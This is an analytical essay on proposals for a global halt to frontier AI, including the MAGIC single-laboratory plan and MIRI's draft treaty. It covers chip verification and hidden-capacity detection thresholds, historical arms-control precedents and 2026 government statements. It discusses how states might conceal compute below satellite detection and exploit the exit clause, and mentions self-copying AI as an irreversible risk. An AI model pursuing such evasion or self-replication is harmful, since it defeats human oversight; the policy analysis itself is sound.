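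If one member suspected another of a violation, it could demand an explanation within five days and ask for a challenge inspection. The host would then have to open the site within 24 hours. A proven violation could bring extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a dangerous project through cyber operations, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force. They could also take these last-resort measures against non-members.

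Two of these provisions look weak. The Executive Council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so China or the United States, where most of the important sites are, could block an inspection of its own territory. The other provision lets a single member take forceful action on what it considers credible evidence. Under the draft, members should try other measures first except in emergencies, but two nuclear powers could disagree about what counts as an emergency. The authors accept that the agreement carries risks, including leaks of sensitive information and some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

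### Finding hidden chips

All these systems depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI agreement and the study by Baker and colleagues, and grouped their measures under three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden capacity. They also asked at what size of facility each task becomes impractical.

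Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips remain fairly workable as facilities shrink. Inspectors can watch each chip at a monitored site, whatever the size of the training run, and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips can be tracked from the few factories that make them. Finding hidden capacity is the first task to fail, because a small data centre leaves fewer traces and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

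Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures largely from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them but has located facilities housing only 15% of the chips. More could be located, since the project looked only for large, visible sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips but would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

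Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The evidence for this threshold is thin because it comes from one analysis, in which a computer program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed the few smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but a state that tried to conceal a facility might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

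The table compares these sizes with two proposed limits, assuming the same working speed per chip as before. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a site of each size.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | probably fairly easy |
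| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years | may be quite difficult |

The available detection methods suit a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which only a very large site could exceed in a reasonable time, but are poorly suited to a limit of 10^24, which a site too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed within a month. The MAGIC proposal calls for lowering the limit as training methods improve, and each cut would make more of the possible violations hard to detect. At the level that would now match the original limit, about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a hundred H100s could exceed the limit in 11 days.

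Good control of new chips would make hidden computing capacity less of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would then need to search for it only when the agreement began, and that any secret stock would gradually lose its value because AI chips typically last only a few years. The early years would therefore be the most dangerous. Restrictions on research would also help, by slowing the decline in the amount of compute needed to violate the ban.

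### What governments could not undo

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI at all, and Barnett judges how easily governments could reverse each one. These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons are mostly convincing.

Barnett rates four as reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections and a lack of credible enforcement. Political leaders can change their minds about both. Six would be difficult to reverse, among them the spread of untracked chips and the loss of today's concentrated supply chain. The remaining five would be almost impossible to reverse:

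- continued progress in training methods;
- new approaches to AI, including those that gain ability from longer inference;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of AI that can operate and copy itself without human help.

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could substantially help build a more harmful successor. Developing such a model is hard to undo even if nobody releases it, because no known method can prove to another state that every copy is gone. The leading models with downloadable weights are only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and developers save many versions during training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference on small clusters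 as well as large training runs, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

This supports the MAGIC proposal's argument that control has to come before a model exists. A late ban would need to cover far more than training, and the proposal makes no provision for that. MAGIC's own laboratory would face the same difficulty. If its researchers trained a model and then judged it too dangerous to keep, they could not prove to the member states that they had destroyed it.

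## What past treaties and present governments show about a global halt

States have agreed several times to give up or contain a dangerous technology, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite some of those agreements as evidence that an institution like MAGIC can work. Their paper's conclusion gives three examples: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer; the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents and other intellectual property.

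Nuclear controls play only a small part in the paper, although its summary uses the word "nonproliferation". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) appears only in footnotes, as a model for inspecting data centres, for vetting staff and for an auditing body that could exist alongside MAGIC.

Miotti makes the fuller nuclear comparison in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, a TIME article written shortly before the 2023 summit. Miotti credits the IAEA and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with helping humanity survive the nuclear age, and likens a limit on computing power to the way the world already deals with uranium. The 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, takes some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

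### Secrecy, patents and shared laboratories

Two of the paper's three main examples give it little support. The US Army hid the Manhattan Project from the public and from most of the 130,000 people who worked on it, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets details of the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. A spy at MAGIC could do more damage, because a stolen model can be copied without a factory.

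TRIPS is an odd example of sharing. It obliges most countries to grant patents of at least 20 years, including on medicines, which many developing countries had not done before. The access to medicines that the MAGIC proposal refers to comes from exceptions to the agreement, mainly a government's right to let another manufacturer make a drug without the patent owner's consent. Developing countries had to campaign until 2001 to have that right clearly confirmed. Countries that joined MAGIC for a share of its benefits might face a similar struggle.

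A footnote also cites CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, as projects that control a technology by concentrating it in one place. They have few rivals because such facilities are expensive to build. No law stops another country from building a larger collider, and CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results. MAGIC, by contrast, would be secretive. Many companies can afford the chips for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so only the ban could protect MAGIC's monopoly.

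### The nuclear bargain and its inspectors

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes nuclear power as a sort of compensation for the countries that went without the bomb.

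MAGIC offers a similar exchange, in which most countries give up advanced AI and receive a share of the benefits. It is fairer in one respect, because no country would keep a frontier laboratory of its own. But the NPT shows how hard it is to enforce the stronger side's promises. The five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than half a century later, and other members regularly complain about this.

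The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. Alliances and pressure from the superpowers deserve part of the credit for the lower number.

Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and reports every change. Inspectors check these records against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month.

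These rules don't cap how much uranium a country may own, so Miotti's comparison is loose. A compute cap would be stricter than the nuclear system, which lets states do almost anything with declared material except make weapons.

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, but they checked what Iraq declared and had little power to look elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at the same centre. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and most countries have since accepted it. An AI agreement could include such powers from the start, but states granted them to nuclear inspectors only after the discovery of Iraq's nearly successful bomb programme.

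Other countries knew roughly what was happening in North Korea's nuclear programme but could not agree on a way to stop it. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze the known programme from 1994, but in 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

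The draft AI treaty copies the NPT's exit clause almost word for word. A member may leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but must give six months' notice instead of the NPT's three. A country could therefore buy 10,000 H100 chips for permitted work, obey the 10^24 FLOP limit until its notice expired, and exceed it about three days later. The notice would give other members time to respond, but the draft does not specify how they should.

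### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only when senior scientists began defecting in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Members of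 the convention later held talks on a system of inspections, but these collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

This is the clearest historical warning for an AI ban. A great power signed, cheated on a huge scale and kept most of it hidden for over 15 years. Whistleblowers eventually exposed the cheating, but violations of an AI agreement would have to be found much sooner. Under the draft AI treaty, members would also have to report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

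The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, has a much better inspection system. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, which shows that states will accept inspections across a large civilian industry. By 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again.

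A member of the convention can also demand a surprise inspection of another member, and the governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. This rule is stronger than the one in MIRI's draft AI agreement, which requires its council to approve each such inspection by consensus. But no member requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing.

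### The Montreal Protocol

The best of the paper's own examples is the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It first required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every UN member state eventually joined. Miotti returned to the example in TIME two years after the MAGIC paper. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) describes the ozone hole as an existential threat that the world stopped by quickly coming together. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, also drew on the treaty for lessons about AI in a podcast episode, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025).

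Substitutes made the agreement much easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had studied replacements in the 1970s but saw little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheaper. Once governments began to restrict CFCs, DuPont and its competitors could expect a market for the alternatives. Hausenloy and colleagues want restrictions on AI to create a market for safer alternatives in the same way, and they cite unleaded petrol as another product that became competitive after governments restricted the leaded kind.

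The history of the Montreal Protocol supports one of the paper's claims, that a ban can make companies develop a safer product that the market had neglected. But chemists in 1987 knew which molecules to try and could measure whether they harmed ozone. AI researchers have no tested design that is both safe and as capable as ordinary models. Even the hydrofluorocarbons that the paper calls safer, which spare the ozone layer, are powerful greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

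Much of the remaining pressure to join came from trade rules. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted trade in products containing CFCs, so a country that stayed out risked losing customers as well as supplies. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund. MAGIC's plan to deny chips to non-members uses similar trade pressure.

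The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. The draft AI treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

CFCs are also easier to detect than forbidden training runs. They mix into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, while a training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

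### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for MAGIC, which the proposal does not mention, is the International Atomic Development Authority. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed it in June 1946. The authority would have owned or managed all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, licensed and inspected safer work, and been the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could not have done dangerous work of their own.

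Baruch based the plan on a report written a few months earlier by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. The group doubted that inspection alone could work, because inspectors would have to prove what each government meant to do with the product of its enrichment plants. If only the authority could run such plants, finding any other plant would prove a violation. MAGIC's monopoly would have the same advantage, since inspectors who found a large training run elsewhere would not need to argue about its purpose.

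The plan failed mainly because the two leading powers did not trust each other. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. The Soviet Union also objected to foreign inspectors and to Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment of violators, since it expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

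Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. The MAGIC proposal avoids one of that plan's problems because it would begin with national bans in the United States and other leading countries, so the leader would stop before asking its rivals to do so. It does not settle the other disputes, including who could veto a punishment and how much influence each power would have over the laboratory.

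In 1946, Oppenheimer's group wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great advantage. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single neutral site and suggest Singapore, partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China. A single site is easier to guard against spies, but a country that captured it might gain the world's most advanced AI.

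Some critics would object to the monopoly even if nobody captured it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that a ban on superintelligence could be enforced only by creating a sanctioned institution to build it. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because it would give sole control of the technology to a group of governments that already control armies and police. His claim about enforcement seems too strong, since a ban can exist without such an institution. But his concern about power applies directly to MAGIC, and neither the paper nor Miotti's article answers it.

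### How far chips resemble uranium

Like fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, compute is physical and hard to make without large, expensive factories. Chip production is in some ways easier to control, because one company makes almost all the advanced processors, while many countries mine uranium. Inspectors could also account for chips and the hours they run, much as the IAEA accounts for kilograms of fissile material.

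The differences between controlling nuclear material and controlling AI chips are larger than the similarities. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, so civilian and military material are physically different. The same H100 chip can serve a hospital, a bank or a forbidden training run without alteration. Inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a wiped surface years later, but a chip may carry no trace of a training run once it has finished.

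The amount of material needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable. The IAEA has used its figures of 8 and 25 kilograms for decades, whereas the compute needed for a given AI result may have fallen by a factor of about 27 since late 2023. Anyone who steals a model can also copy it as often as they like, which is impossible with plutonium. Nuclear inspectors can therefore keep a country from a bomb by guarding the material, but guarding chips helps only until somebody has trained the model and released or leaked it.

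Supporters of the comparison can fairly reply that, although no two technologies are alike, the treaties show what states will accept. Before 1945 few governments would have let foreign officials inspect their most sensitive industries, and now most do. The FAR.AI talk treats the NPT, the weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol as useful analogies for an AI treaty.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls the comparison between AI and the immediate effects of nuclear war a "misleadingly simple analogy" and warns that it encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. This criticism concerns the kind of harm AI might do and has little bearing on whether inspectors could count chips. The nuclear comparison is most useful for practical questions like that one, and is much weaker evidence that a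 ban would last.

### Governments and companies in 2026

By 2026 far more people in power were worried about advanced AI than when the MAGIC paper appeared, but most of them asked for measures milder than a ban. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that three leaders of AI companies had proposed bodies to set standards, certify models and limit access to the most dangerous ones. All three wanted the United States to set the terms, and none called for a broad crackdown.

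Later that month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

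The statement also supports part of the case for MAGIC, because its signatories say that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, company leaders went further and called for a "pause", according to Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The campaign group took the warning seriously but did not trust the industry to regulate itself.

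On 21 September a group of governments published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's website listed leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. These measures would provide oversight but would not halt AI development or require it to slow down, although such an institution could one day help to enforce a limit.

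*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that, in the same week at the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

The clearest demand for a halt came from civil society on 29 September, when more than 60 organisations and experts called for an immediate global halt to developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. They also called on governments to negotiate a binding agreement and on investors to stop financing such models. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives the text.

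The moratorium would last until five conditions were met, including independent certification, disclosure of safety failures and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control. Unlike the halt proposed in the MAGIC paper, it would stop deployment and sale as well as training. It also gives regulators a clearer idea of when the halt could end, and it does not call for an exempt laboratory.

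Britain, France and Japan, which were missing in September, joined six other governments and nine companies in signing a declaration in Paris on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. That resembles the power to abort a run that the MAGIC paper calls for, except that the developers would hold it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. The signatories also declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which fits poorly with putting a single laboratory in charge of frontier AI.

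Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes to reach a deal, the Manchester Compact, while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Those are again forms of oversight. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's own AI Security Institute has said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

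No government is known to have backed a worldwide ban with a single exempt laboratory. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) puts the ban first and argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The United States and China, the two countries that the MAGIC paper names as possible champions, signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving further apart.
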